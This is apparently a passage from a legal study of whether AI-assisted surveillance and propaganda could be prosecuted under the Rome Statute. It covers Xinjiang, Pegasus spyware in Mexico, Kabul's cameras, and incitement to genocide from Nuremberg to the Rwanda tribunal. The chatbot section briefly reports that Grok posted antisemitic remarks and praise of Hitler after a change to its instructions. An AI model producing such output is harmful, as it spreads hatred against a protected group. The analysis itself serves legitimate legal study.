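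Because the system operated openly, a prosecutor could more easily count people the police never detained as victims. Residents routinely passed through checkpoints, and the government sent more than a million officials to stay in the homes of families, most of them Uyghur. Uyghurs who have since left the country could testify to how that pressure changed their lives. The 1.8 million Zapya users are harder to include as a group because many of them probably never knew about the search.

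The biggest obstacle to prosecuting surveillance in Xinjiang is finding a court with jurisdiction. China has not joined the Rome Statute, and in 2020 the ICC prosecutor declined to pursue a complaint from Uyghur groups.

### How much of it is AI

AI did less of this work than descriptions of "predictive policing" suggest. The checks that Human Rights Watch found in the app looked like simple conditional rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's owner. Human Rights Watch also reported in 2023 that police in Ürümqi had searched 1.2 million phones for about 50,000 banned files, but the software compared digital fingerprints, which needs no AI. People did much of the rest. The Karakax List, a leaked file on more than 300 detainees, records officials' views on whether each one should stay in the camp, with reasons such as a beard, a veil or a passport application.

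Facial recognition is the clearest exception. In April 2019 the New York Times reported that police in several Chinese cities were using it to pick out Uyghurs by their appearance. In Sanmenxia, a city in central China, the system had checked 500,000 times in one month whether residents were Uyghurs. This would give a prosecutor very strong evidence of discrimination, because the software was used to identify people by ethnicity.

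Limited newer evidence points towards greater use of AI to monitor Uyghurs. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a ChatGPT user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked for help planning a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. The request does not show that anyone built the system. Two months later, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that Chinese institutions were developing language models for Uyghur and other minority languages, partly to monitor what people write in them.

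### Mexico: spyware and the president's press conferences

The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Bajo ataque* ("Under attack") on 24 September 2026. It covers the presidency of Andrés Manuel López Obrador, from December 2018 to September 2024. The centre counted 337 killings, according to Diario de Yucatán's *Berkeley documenta 337 asesinatos de periodistas durante sexenio de AMLO* (2026). The victims were 78 journalists and 259 human rights defenders, although the headline describes them all as journalists. The centre has put 75 case files and a database of victims online, according to Al Calor Político's *Plantean investigar persecución contra periodistas y defensores en sexenio de AMLO* (2026).

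On the same day Lindsay Freeman, a researcher at the centre, set out the legal case in *Persecution by Other Means* (2026). She argues that five practices worked together: vilification by officials, coordinated online harassment, spyware, lawsuits against critics, and a failure to punish attackers. She told Martínez Chacón (2026), in *Una campaña contra críticos*, that the practices together look like a concerted campaign against people trying to hold the powerful to account.

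Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone and can switch on its microphone and camera. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed in *New Pegasus Spyware Abuses Identified in Mexico* (2022) that Pegasus had infected four people's phones between 2019 and 2021. The attacks were "zero-click", so the victims did not have to open anything. One victim, Raymundo Ramos, documents abuses by the armed forces in the state of Tamaulipas. Pegasus infected his phone at least three times in August and September 2020, after he had spoken to the media about a video of soldiers killing civilians. It also infected the phone of a journalist at the news site Animal Político on the day they published a report on abuses by the armed forces. The other two victims were the journalist Ricardo Raphael and an opposition member of congress.

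The timing suggests that the army was responsible, but Citizen Lab could not tie the infections to a particular NSO customer. It noted that the victims would interest parts of the Mexican government and, in some cases, drug cartels. ARTICLE 19's *New cases of espionage with Pegasus in Mexico must not go unpunished* (2022) reported a "high degree of probability" that the army was behind the attacks and added that the army had no power to intercept civilians' private communications. The Mexican group R3D, which led the investigation, also found recent contracts between the defence ministry and companies linked to earlier sales of Pegasus. Freeman relies on this work and on military documents that leaked in 2022.

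The vilification is easier to document because much of it was televised. The centre found that López Obrador spoke out against journalists he identified as adversaries, according to López-Dóriga Digital's *Universidad de Berkeley documenta violencia, acoso y espionaje contra la prensa* (2026). He held a press conference almost every weekday morning, and at one in February 2024 he read out a New York Times reporter's phone number. *Las formas del asedio* (2025), by the Mexican women's media organisation CIMAC, opens with testimony about the ridicule that came with covering these conferences.

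### The Mexican government's position

López Obrador denied the spying in 2021, saying, "The government does not spy on anyone," in Citizen Lab's translation. The New York Times later reported that someone had repeatedly used Pegasus against Alejandro Encinas, his deputy interior minister for human rights. The National Human Rights Commission responded that it had found no evidence of the federal government using Pegasus or spying, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico's human rights agency finds no evidence of state espionage*.

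The government blamed the killings on organised crime or personal motives, as earlier governments had. The Índice de Chapultepec, a press freedom index, criticises the government for lumping different kinds of crime together and warns that this discourages witnesses.

### Mexico against the elements

For the journalists, Freeman must show persecution on political grounds, and this part of the argument is sound. A president who calls reporters his adversaries has come close to stating a political motive. When ICC judges authorised an investigation in Burundi in 2017, they accepted that the authorities might have persecuted people on political grounds because they saw them as opponents. The political ground is less certain for the 259 defenders, who make up more than three quarters of the dead, because the president's remarks about the press are weak evidence of why anyone killed them.

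The connected crime is murder, but none of the four people in Citizen Lab's report was murdered. Also, if a cartel kills a reporter for its own reasons, the killing is not part of a government's attack on civilians. Freeman's fifth practice, impunity, is meant to link such killings to the government. But under the Elements of Crimes, a court cannot infer a policy of attacking civilians from inaction alone. Prosecutors would need further evidence, such as an order to drop a case or proof that soldiers passed information from a hacked phone to the killers.

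The history is also evidence against a policy particular to López Obrador's government. ARTICLE 19's *Derechos pendientes* (2024) treats violence against the press as an authoritarian legacy that governments between 1997 and 2018 failed to undo and that persisted or got worse under him. Pegasus was in Mexico before he took office, and at least 50 people close to him, including his wife and children, appear to have been potential targets in 2016 and 2017.

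If the army did the later spying, then either the president lied, a possibility that ARTICLE 19 raised, or the army acted without his knowledge. The report that Encinas was a target makes the second possibility more plausible. The army is part of the state, so its own policy might count as state policy. But if it acted without the president's knowledge, the evidence of vilification would concern one group of officials and the evidence of spying another, which is a problem for a theory that depends on a concerted campaign.

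Counts of journalists killed in Mexico differ, and a defence lawyer would certainly ask why. Vocero published a count of at least 46 killed between December 2018 and March 2024, among 3,408 attacks on the press. Berkeley's figure of 78 covers six more months, which is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The two counts probably differ on who is a journalist, or on whether the killing must have been connected with the victim's work.

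Freeman is asking only for a preliminary examination, in which the prosecutor's office decides whether there are grounds to open an investigation. Al Calor Político notes that her article reports neither an ICC investigation nor any court ruling on the facts. The evidence looks substantial for an examination, but it would not yet support a charge against any named person.

Mexico is also a weak precedent for *mass* surveillance. The forensic evidence covers four phones, and Pegasus attacks exploit software flaws, with no documented role for AI. The case is mainly useful for showing how targeted spying could count towards persecution when it occurs amid violence and public hostility.

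### Afghanistan: the warrants and the cameras

The ICC's July 2025 warrants name Haibatullah Akhundzada, the Taliban's supreme leader, and Abdul Hakim Haqqani, their chief justice. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the two men had ordered, induced or solicited persecution on gender grounds from the Taliban's capture of Kabul in August 2021 until at least January 2025. The victims include women and girls and people whose sexuality or gender identity did not fit Taliban policy. The judges added persecution on political grounds because the Taliban had also targeted people they regarded as allies of women and girls.

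The charges rest mainly on the Taliban's rules, which barred girls from school after the age of about 12, barred women from universities and most jobs, and restricted how women could dress and travel. The court's public summary lists murder, imprisonment, torture, rape and enforced disappearance as connected crimes, and it does not mention cameras or any other surveillance technology. The judges kept the warrants under seal, so the warrants could include a passage on surveillance. The case does not need one, because the Taliban can deny girls an education by closing schools to them, without watching them.

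The Taliban have mostly relied on people to carry out surveillance. An August 2024 law requires women to cover their faces in public and empowers morality ministry inspectors to enforce it. Officials also hold male relatives responsible for how women behave.

In early 2025 the Kabul police let BBC reporters into their control room and said they had 90,000 cameras, compared with 850 before the Taliban takeover. The software sorted faces by age, gender, and whether the person had a beard or a mask. Residents said the Taliban had made them pay towards the cameras. A police spokesman said the cameras were for fighting crime, but women told the BBC they feared the police would use them to enforce the dress rules.

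That fear is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that a camera has led to an arrest. In Iran, by contrast, the UN fact-finding mission tied facial recognition and the Nazer app directly to enforcing veiling. To bring the Kabul network into the Afghan case, prosecutors would need similar proof, such as evidence that police detained a woman after a match, or an instruction to search the footage for uncovered faces. They could then ask the judges to amend the warrants, or seek new ones for the police commanders who run the network.

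### The three cases compared

| What the prosecutor needs | Xinjiang | Mexico | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A connected crime | Strong: mass detention | Many murders, but the state's part in most is unproven | Strong: ICC judges have accepted several, at the warrant stage |
| A state policy | Strong: internal police bulletins | Weak: the violence is older, and the army may have acted alone | Strong: published decrees |
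| A targeted group | Strong: ethnicity and religion | Good for journalists, less certain for other defenders | Strong: gender |
| A severe loss of rights | Strong for detainees, good for others who changed how they lived | Clear for the dead, uncertain for people whose phones the spyware infected | Strong |
| Proof that surveillance helped cause the loss | Strong: flags came before detentions | Partial: four infected phones and no identified operator | None so far |
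| Work done by AI | Some: facial recognition, alongside simple rules and a great deal of human labour | None documented | Some in the cameras, none in the public charges |

Of the three cases, only Xinjiang comes close to AI-enabled mass surveillance, and even there the most damaging evidence concerns fairly crude software. That would help a prosecutor. An official had to write the rule that sends police after Zapya users, or the form with a category for unofficial imams, and these documents can be shown to a judge. If a trained model did the flagging instead, there might be no written criteria.

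## Propaganda as incitement to genocide

The four people in Case B show messages to 5 million people, and others do the killing. Direct and public incitement to genocide is the one offence in international criminal law that covers the words alone, and a court can convict even if every listener ignores them. Judges have applied it to a mayor, a journalist, a newspaper editor and a singer, but never to a recommender system or a language model. Zarmsky (2024) found in *Is International Criminal Law Ready to Accommodate Online Harm?* that no international trial had yet dealt with online hate speech of any kind.

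### Streicher and Fritzsche

Julius Streicher and Hans Fritzsche, tried at Nuremberg, were the first propagandists to face an international court. Streicher published *Der Stürmer*, a weekly newspaper devoted to hatred of Jews. He had no part in planning the war or running the camps. The prosecution produced 23 articles from 1938 to 1941 that called for the extermination of the Jews, and the judges found that he kept making such calls after he knew that the Germans were killing Jews in the occupied east. They convicted him of crimes against humanity, and the Allies hanged him in October 1946.

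Fritzsche ran the radio division of the propaganda ministry and gave regular broadcasts. He blamed the war on the Jews and told listeners that their fate had turned out "as unpleasant as the Fuehrer predicted". The judges acquitted him. They found that his speeches did not urge persecution or extermination, that nothing showed he knew of the killings, and that he had twice tried to have *Der Stürmer* suppressed. Some of his news was false, but the prosecution had not proved that he knew it. The judges also thought he was too junior for them to infer that he had devised the propaganda campaigns. In their view, he wanted to rally Germans behind Hitler and the war.

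Defence lawyers have since argued from these two verdicts that only an explicit call for extermination is criminal. The appeals judges of the Rwanda tribunal (ICTR) rejected that reading in 2007. They said Fritzsche was acquitted because he had not meant to incite atrocities, regardless of his wording. They also pointed out that neither man had been charged with inciting genocide, because that crime did not exist in 1946.

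### The 1948 compromise

States created the offence two years later, in the Genocide Convention. The United States proposed leaving incitement out, but lost the vote 27 to 16, with five abstentions. Many of the delegations that voted against the proposal said that a treaty meant to prevent genocide had to punish incitement even before anyone acted on it. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to also criminalise propaganda that stirred up racial, national or religious hatred. The other delegates rejected this because hatred in general fell outside the treaty.

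The Genocide Convention's drafters made it a crime to call for genocide but chose not to criminalize propaganda that prepares people to accept it. Most AI propaganda will probably be of the second kind.

### A mayor, a journalist and a singer

The trial of Jean-Paul Akayesu, mayor of the rural commune of Taba in Rwanda, was the first to test the offence of incitement to genocide before an international court. At least 2,000 people died in Taba in 1994 (Amann, 2017, *Prosecutor v. Akayesu*). On 19 April 1994, Akayesu spoke to a crowd of more than 100 people gathered around the body of a young militiaman. He urged them to unite and eliminate the accomplices of the Inkotanyi, a name for the mainly Tutsi rebels of the Rwandan Patriotic Front. After hearing a linguist testify on how Rwandans used the word, the judges found that the crowd had understood his speech as a call to kill Tutsis in general.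 In September 1998 the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) convicted Akayesu on nine of 15 counts, including genocide and direct and public incitement to commit genocide, in the first genocide verdict by any international court.

Georges Ruggiu, a Belgian-Italian presenter on the radio station RTLM, pleaded guilty to incitement in 2000 and received a 12-year sentence (*UN Court Slashes Sentences on Media Bosses*, 2007). In his plea, he admitted that the phrase "go to work", which sounds harmless in translation, had become code for killing Tutsis and Hutu opponents of the government.

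Simon Bikindi's case shows a limit of the offence of incitement to genocide. The ICTR's *The Prosecutor v. Simon Bikindi* (2008) describes him as a famous composer and singer who worked at the youth ministry. The judges found that his songs spread ethnic hatred and that others used them in 1994 to incite people to kill. They did not convict him for the songs, because he had written them earlier and the prosecution had not proved that he wrote them for that purpose or had any part in broadcasting them in 1994. They convicted him because, during a drive in late June 1994, he told people through a loudspeaker on a vehicle to rise up and exterminate the Tutsis. He was sentenced to 15 years.

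### The Media case

The largest of these trials concerned RTLM itself and the newspaper *Kangura*. Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian, and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a lawyer and politician, helped found the station, which went on air in July 1993. Hassan Ngeze owned and edited the newspaper. After the president's plane was shot down on 6 April 1994 and the genocide began, RTLM presenters called for the killing of Tutsis. In a broadcast on 4 June, one of them told listeners to recognise the enemy by his height and small nose, and then to break the nose.

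In December 2003 the trial judges convicted all three men of genocide, incitement and other crimes, and sentenced Nahimana and Ngeze to life in prison and Barayagwiza to 35 years. In November 2007 the appeals judges overturned much of the judgment, for reasons that are important for prosecuting a stream of content.

The tribunal could try only crimes committed in 1994. The trial judges had nevertheless relied on broadcasts from 1993, reasoning that incitement continues until the genocide it calls for is complete. The appeals judges held instead that the crime ends as soon as someone speaks or publishes the words, although the effects may last. Earlier broadcasts could still serve as context for how listeners understood the later ones.

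The trial judges had also condemned RTLM's output without always specifying which broadcasts were criminal. According to the ICTR's *Summary of Judgement* (2007), the appeals judges found this to be an error and reviewed the broadcasts themselves. They concluded that none of those they examined from between 1 January and 6 April 1994 was direct incitement to genocide, though some after that date were. According to Nahimana's lawyers' summary of the findings against it, the earlier output had stereotyped Tutsis, equated them with the enemy and named individuals as rebels. The judges could treat this as hate speech, but it did not call on anyone to commit genocide.

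Only the broadcasts after 6 April counted as incitement, so each man's liability depended on his role after that date. Nothing in the record suggested that Nahimana had played an active part in those broadcasts, so the judges overturned his conviction for inciting genocide in person. They upheld a narrower conviction for failing as a superior to prevent or punish his staff's incitement. He clearly had the power to stop them, because he had once intervened successfully to end RTLM's attacks on the UN peacekeepers and their commander. The judges did not hold Barayagwiza liable on this count, because the prosecution had proved his control over the journalists only for the period before 6 April.

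The appeals judges upheld Ngeze's conviction because of some *Kangura* articles from 1994. The trial judges had also counted his older issues, because a competition in March 1994 encouraged readers to go back to them. The appeals judges rejected this, partly because nobody had proved that all the old issues were available again. The final sentences were 30 years for Nahimana, 32 for Barayagwiza (*Three Appeals Chamber Hearings During the Week*, 2007) and 35 for Ngeze.

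### The elements at the ICC

Article 25(3)(e) of the Rome Statute makes it a crime to directly and publicly incite others to commit genocide. The accused must also intend to destroy a protected group, which is the aim that defines genocide. A call to wipe out a political party does not qualify, because political parties are not protected groups. A call to drive a minority out of a region does not qualify either, unless the speaker intends the expulsion to destroy the group. This limit excludes a lot of real propaganda, because much of it calls for expulsion.

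Incitement also differs from instigation, which is punishable only if someone commits or attempts the crime. Under the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's draft cyber policy, prosecutors would not have to show that the words contributed to a killing, even if a genocide took place. The office thought incitement was the most likely standalone charge against someone who acts only online, and had no doubt that social media posts could qualify. However, it would take an actual genocide into account when assessing whether a case was grave enough.

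The Genocide Convention and the Rwanda tribunal's statute list incitement as a punishable act separate from genocide, but the Rome Statute puts it in Article 25, among the forms of participation in a crime. The lawyer Thomas Davies argued in 2009 that this change weakened the offence. If incitement is only a way of taking part in genocide, it is doubtful that a superior can be guilty of failing to prevent it, which was the only remaining basis for Nahimana's incitement conviction. ICC judges have never had to decide the point.

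The Statute has no equivalent incitement offence for crimes against humanity or war crimes. A minister who broadcasts a call to torture every prisoner commits no offence under the Statute if nobody obeys. GMA Network reports that the final cyber policy lists online messages calling for international crimes as potentially unlawful, which may give a different impression, but calls for crimes other than genocide still require a connected crime.

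### Who decides what the words mean

Incitement can be "direct" without being explicit. In *Akayesu* the judges asked whether the people for whom the message was intended "immediately grasped the implication thereof". A sentence that is direct in one country can therefore be meaningless in another. The *Media* appeal judges adopted this approach but held that a court must acquit if the words are still ambiguous after it has considered the language, the place and the moment.

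Events after a speech can help show how its audience understood it, because listeners who go on to kill may have taken it as an order. But the judges warned that these events can never be the only evidence of the speaker's intent, since a genocide may have other causes. They also allowed the speaker's political affiliation as context, but not as a reason to apply a stricter test.

Defendants say that this leaves too much to interpretation. Nahimana pointed to Léon Mugesera, a Rwandan politician whose 1992 speech came before the Canadian courts when Canada tried to deport him. The Federal Court of Appeal found that the speech was not incitement, but in 2005 the Supreme Court found that it was. Nahimana argued that a speaker cannot be expected to know the law if judges themselves differ. The Rwanda tribunal dismissed this in a footnote, reasoning that the higher court had simply corrected the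 lower one. That answer is too quick, because able judges on both courts had the same text and expert evidence and still read the speech in opposite ways. A prosecutor with thousands of short machine-written posts in a local slang will meet the same problem many times over.

### A different message for each recipient

In 1996, the International Law Commission described public incitement as a call to a number of people in a public place, or to the general public through mass media. Akayesu spoke in a public place, and RTLM was a mass medium. Case B fits neither description neatly, because each of the 5 million recipients may see words that nobody else sees.

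The defence has a good precedent in the case of Callixte Kalimanzira, a senior official in Rwanda's interior ministry who had urged people at roadblocks to kill Tutsis. In 2010 the tribunal's appeals judges overturned his incitement convictions for those words because only the small groups guarding the roadblocks had heard them. The judges noted that the drafters of the Genocide Convention had deliberately removed private incitement, which the drafters understood to include conversations, private meetings and messages. A defence lawyer would argue that a text written for one reader is a private message, even if 5 million such texts are sent. The strict reading required by Article 22 supports that argument.

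A prosecutor could answer that Kalimanzira addressed a small, closed audience, while the ministry in Case B addressed anyone the platform could reach. If every message makes the same call in different words, the ministry has published one call in 5 million versions, just as a government that has a speech translated into 20 languages has still made one speech.

The prosecutor has the stronger argument as long as everyone receives the same call. But if 300 members of a militia receive a call to kill while everyone else receives complaints about crime and house prices, the case looks much more like the roadblocks. The campaign as a whole is fully public, but the call went only to 300 chosen people.

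Whether incitement is public also depends on the channel. A post on an open page is public even if the recommender system shows it to only a few users, because anyone could have found it. Adverts that only their targets can see are harder to classify, and direct messages are the hardest. The prosecutor's draft gives social media postings as its example and does not discuss targeted adverts or direct messages.

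Personalisation also splits the audience whose understanding judges must assess. In *Akayesu*, one linguist could explain one word to the court. If a model writes in the idiom of each town and age group, prosecutors need evidence of how recipients understood each idiom. The ministry may have collected some of that evidence itself, because a campaign that tests several versions of a message records how people responded to each.

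### When every item is mild

Suppose a man's feed shows him three posts over a month. The first is a video that calls a minority group rats. The second praises a town that "dealt with its rats" in a massacre his grandparents remember. The third says there will be rats at the market on Thursday. Someone who saw only the third post would think it was about actual rats.

The prosecution in the *Media* case argued that several messages on one theme could be a single act of incitement. Nahimana replied that this would criminalize "programming", a mass of lawful statements by different people, and that no journalist could know in advance where the limit lay. The appeals judges found that they did not need to decide the question, but the rest of their reasoning shows how a court would probably approach it. They looked for particular broadcasts that were criminal and used earlier broadcasts to interpret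 later ones. A prosecutor would therefore charge the market notice and use the video and the post to prove what it meant.

Without the notice, the case fails. The video and the post promote contempt and perhaps admiration for a massacre, but neither contains a call for the man to do anything. Each is at most the kind of "vague or indirect suggestion" that the International Law Commission excluded, and together they still do not amount to a call. The same is true of much of what the Myanmar military posted on Facebook before and during its campaign against the Rohingya. Zarmsky thinks speech like RTLM's would probably be incitement if it appeared on social media, and she is surely right. But two of the posts she cites, a claim that Islam threatens Buddhism and a false story about a rape, resemble RTLM's broadcasts before 6 April.

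AI weakens Nahimana's objection in one respect. His programmes had many authors, so it was unfair to treat them as one statement. If an operator asks a model for 30 posts that together will leave readers ready to kill, though no single post calls for killing, the series has one author with one plan, and the request proves it. A court might then accept the series as one incitement, though it would be the first to do so. The prosecutor would need logs of the request and of what each user saw, which the platform may not hand over. Zarmsky notes that The Gambia had to go to an American court to seek Facebook's records for its genocide case against Myanmar, and that the ICC cannot compel a company to cooperate.

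### A chatbot's answer

A chatbot message telling one user to kill his neighbours is not public incitement, because only he saw it and the drafters of the Genocide Convention left out private conversations. Nobody can be charged, either, unless a person intended the chatbot to produce that message, and this question of intent arises whenever a machine generates the text.

It would be different if a ministry instructed a chatbot to urge killing whenever a user mentioned the minority, and then offered it to the whole country. Each conversation would still be private, but the call to kill would be available to everyone. In the 1970s, John Ross Taylor and his Western Guard Party invited people in Toronto to dial a number and listen to recorded messages against Jews. When Canada's Supreme Court upheld the law against such messages in 1990, the judges accepted that phone calls are usually private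 but saw the repeated recordings as part of a larger public scheme. The case arose under a human rights statute, not a criminal one, and a court in The Hague would be free to ignore it, but its reasoning applies well to the chatbot.

Some chatbot output is public. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed a change to the system's instructions. The posts were clearly public, but it would be hard to show that they called for the destruction of a group, and harder still to show that anyone at xAI wanted them to.

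A user who gets a model to write a call for genocide and then posts it can be prosecuted for incitement on the same basis as any other speaker. The same applies to a person who publishes a deepfake to incite genocide. The ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise before the ICC, asked the prosecutor to mention deepfakes used for incitement.

### Ranking and amplification

Recommender systems usually write nothing, so it is an open question whether the person who sets one up can be said to incite.

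There is a respectable argument that people who amplify someone else's call to genocide can be prosecuted for incitement. The trial judges in the *Media* case relied on earlier decisions for the principle that editors and publishers are responsible for the media they control, and they stressed that the accused had used the press and radio to spread the words of many others as well as their own. Ngeze was answerable for what he chose to print. Someone who selects a stranger's call to massacre and shows it to a million people has made the same kind of choice, and has probably done more to spread the call than the stranger did.

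*Of Code and Consequence* (Anand, 2024) treats the *Media* judgment as directly applicable to platforms whose algorithms create and spread vitriolic material. Anand says the appeals judges upheld most of the trial judges' observations. They accepted the trial judges' general approach to the law of incitement but reversed many of the convictions, and the reversals matter most for platforms. Barayagwiza, who had helped run the radio station, was cleared of responsibility for its broadcasts. Nahimana was held liable for his staff's broadcasts because he knew or had reason to know what they were saying and could have stopped them but did not. Neither result supports the idea that controlling a channel is itself incitement.

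In the easy cases, liability depends on intent. If an ordinary recommender system, built to promote whatever keeps people watching, promotes a call for genocide, its designers have been reckless at worst, because they did not aim to destroy a group. An engineer who tunes the system to promote calls to kill a minority, because he wants its members dead, is in the position of a radio producer who broadcasts a recording of such a call every hour. It would be strange to acquit either of them because someone else had produced the content.

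The case of Bikindi's songs suggests that a person who revives old material can commit incitement to genocide even if its author is innocent. The evidence of revival must be exact, however. The *Kangura* competition failed as proof because such evidence was lacking, and a prosecutor who claims that an algorithm revived a post from 2019 will have to show when it did so and who was shown the post.

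A defence lawyer would argue that to incite, in the ordinary meaning of the word, is to urge someone to do something, and that an engineer who changes a number in a ranking formula urges nobody. On that view, the engineer might be an accomplice to the person who wrote the post, but not an inciter. Even accomplice liability is uncertain at the ICC, because it is unclear whether anyone can aid incitement, which the Statute treats as a form of participation.

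### Whether to amend the Statute

Anand argues that the drafters of the Rome Statute wrote for a pre-digital age, and that the meaning of "direct and public" should be reconsidered in light of systems that put engagement ahead of accuracy. He promises in his abstract to discuss proposed amendments, but he mentions amendment only in the conclusion, as one option alongside a bigger budget and a model code, and offers no text. Much of the article concerns the definition of AI, which he regards as a necessary first step. This seems mistaken, because the accused is always a human being, and a court can decide whether that person called for genocide without deciding whether the software counts as AI.

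He is more convincing on the practical obstacles. The ICC has little money, AI cases need expensive experts, states often refuse to cooperate, and operators can hide behind virtual private networks. An amendment would solve none of these problems, but it could usefully settle whether mass personalised messages are public and whether deliberate amplification is incitement. In principle, it could also extend the offence to cover incitement to crimes against humanity.

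Free-expression groups are wary of widening the offence. In its *Comments on the Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025), ARTICLE 19 called "disinformation" too broad a concept for the court to investigate, and asked that any case about expression meet the human rights tests of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality. Its objection to the term concerned a passage on interference with the court's own work, and it did not object to prosecuting incitement to genocide. EFF, a digital rights organisation, also welcomed the draft while asking the prosecutor's office to respect free expression and privacy.

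The Open Society Justice Initiative, which intervened in the *Media* appeal, raised the same worry, that governments would use a loose definition to silence critics. The judges were unconvinced, since treaties already oblige many states to ban hate speech. Events in Rwanda since then suggest that they should have taken the worry more seriously. The opposition leader Victoire Ingabire went to prison there on charges that included minimising the genocide, and in 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Rwanda had violated her freedom of expression.

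On balance, the case for rewriting "direct" is weak. The audience test already covers code words and sequences of messages that end in a call to genocide, and the drafters deliberately excluded the material it leaves out. The case for rewriting "public" is stronger, because nobody in 1948 could send millions of private messages in a few hours.

### Case B with and without a call to kill

The minority in Case B is an ethnic and religious group, so the Statute protects it. Most of the remaining legal questions depend on what the recipients saw.

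| Message in Case B | Public? | Direct? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post telling readers to kill members of the minority | Yes | Yes | Incitement, if the sender had genocidal intent |
| A post using a local code phrase for killing | Yes | Yes, if local readers understood it | The same, but it depends on language evidence |
| A direct message with a call to kill, sent only to a chosen militia | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not incitement |
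| A post telling readers to drive the minority out of the district | Yes | It calls for expulsion | Not incitement to genocide without more |
| A false story that the minority poisoned a well | Yes | No | Hate speech |

Suppose first that 40,000 of the messages told people to kill. The prosecutor can identify them, as the *Media* appeal requires, and can show that they went to ordinary users in many towns. Taking them down an hour later would not undo the offence. If nobody acted on them, though, the ICC might think the case not grave enough to pursue.

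Intent to destroy the group would be difficult to prove. A ministry might call for killings to provoke riots that would justify emergency powers or postpone an election. It would then intend some deaths, perhaps many, without aiming to destroy the minority or a substantial part of it. Fritzsche's judges accepted that he was serving the war effort, and a minister's lawyers would make a similar argument. The best evidence against that argument would be the ministry's instructions to the model and anything officials said about what should become of the minority after the campaign.

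A campaign might contain no explicit call to kill. Its messages might say that the minority is poisoning wells and hoarding weapons, and that "patriots know what to do". That last phrase might be empty rhetoric, or it might be what the local militia said before the last massacre. A court could find it to be direct incitement only in a town where people remember the militia saying it. The killings themselves would help to show how readers understood the phrase, but only if the killers had received those messages. In a personalised campaign, finding the messages on their neighbours' phones would not prove that they had. Messages that merely frightened people, which may be nearly all of those sent, fall outside the offence however many people died.

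## Propaganda that stops short of incitement

Spreading a false story that a minority has poisoned a well is not incitement to genocide, however many people believe it. A prosecutor could still charge persecution, treating the speech itself as the act that harms the group, or instigation, which makes the speaker responsible for a crime that a listener went on to commit. At the ICC, both charges require some crime besides the speech.

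### Speech as an act of persecution

The ICTY, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, first ruled on propaganda that stops short of incitement in February 2001. Prosecutors had accused Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, of encouraging and promoting hatred on political and other grounds. The trial judges convicted him of other crimes but held that this conduct was not, by itself, persecution. They reasoned that the tribunal's statute did not list it as a crime elsewhere, that it was less grave than the other crimes against humanity, and that customary law did not make it a crime. Convicting him of it would therefore have meant punishing him without prior law.

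The Rwanda tribunal's trial judges disagreed, holding in the 2003 *Media* judgment that hate speech against an ethnic group was persecution even if it contained no call to action and had no link to violence. The appeals judges took a narrower view in 2007. They reasoned that hate speech against an ethnic group violates its members' right to dignity, and that inciting violence against them violates their right to security. But they said speech alone could not take anyone's life or liberty, because "other persons need to intervene before such violations can occur".

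The judges found that the violations committed through RTLM's broadcasts after 6 April 1994 were as grave as the other crimes against humanity, because the station mixed its abuse with calls for genocide while people all over Rwanda were killing and raping Tutsis. They rejected the reasoning in *Kordić* because the judges in that case had considered the speech in isolation and asked whether it was already a crime. But they declined to decide whether hate speech that incites no violence could ever be grave enough.

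A persecution charge can cover much more than incitement does. A video that calls a minority rats doesn't call for any action, yet a prosecutor could include it in a persecution charge if a ministry showed it during a massacre, alongside worse material. Timing is the main constraint. The judges held that RTLM's broadcasts between January and 6 April 1994 could not be acts of persecution because nobody had shown that they were part of a widespread or systematic attack on the Tutsis. That excludes propaganda that prepares people for violence in the months before an attack.

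Judge Theodor Meron dissented. *Appeals judgment in media case* (2007), a commentary, summarises his objection as a warning that prosecuting more hate speech threatens freedom of expression. The Open Society Justice Initiative (2006) had already argued in a brief to the court that the trial judges' view of persecution was novel, and that Julius Streicher's conviction was a poor precedent for punishing hatred alone, since the Nuremberg judges convicted him for urging murder while Germans were already murdering Jews. That seems the better reading of the Nuremberg judgment.

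Meron later presided over the appeal in the case of Vojislav Šešelj, leader of the Serbian Radical Party, whom trial judges had acquitted of every charge in 2016. The MICT, which took over the remaining work of both tribunals, heard the appeal. Its *Appeal Judgement Summary for Vojislav Šešelj* (2018) describes a rally on 6 May 1992 in Hrtkovci, a village in the Serbian province of Vojvodina. Šešelj said that "there was no room for Croats in Hrtkovci" and that local Serbs would promptly get rid of those who remained. The crowd chanted "Croats, go to Croatia". Soon afterwards many Croats left amid threats, violence and forced exchanges of houses.

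The appeals judges convicted him for this speech of instigating deportation, forcible transfer and persecution through forced displacement. They also convicted him of committing persecution, because the speech incited violence and so violated the Croats' right to security. They sentenced him to ten years, which his time in custody already covered.

The judgment helps prosecutors with online campaigns because it accepts that a speaker far from the front could take part in an attack. There was no fighting in Vojvodina, and the trial judges had thought this meant that the events in Hrtkovci could not be crimes against humanity. The appeals judges instead treated Croatia, Bosnia and Vojvodina as the scene of a single attack.

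None of these judges convicted anyone for speech with no violence around it. *Kordić* rules out such a conviction, the *Media* appeal leaves it open, and the question did not arise in *Šešelj*. It matters less at the ICC, where persecution needs a connected crime, so hate speech does not qualify in a country where nobody is killing, detaining or expelling the group. The hard case is a ministry that spreads contempt for a minority, without calling for any action against it, while soldiers of the same government expel its members. The connection exists, at least on the broader reading. Whether contempt is a severe enough deprivation would probably depend on what else the government had deprived the group of.

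### Instigation

Article 25(3)(b) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who "solicits or induces" a crime that is then committed or attempted. Older tribunals called this instigation. It applies to every crime the ICC can try, and the words need not be public. A private message telling 300 militia members to kill is doubtful as incitement, but it would naturally count as instigation if they then carry out the killings.

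When propaganda stops short of incitement, the prosecutor must prove that it had an effect. The tribunals asked whether the words contributed substantially to the perpetrator's conduct. The speaker can be guilty even if the crime might have happened anyway. In a 2016 case about bribed witnesses, ICC trial judges similarly required inducement to have a direct effect on the offence.

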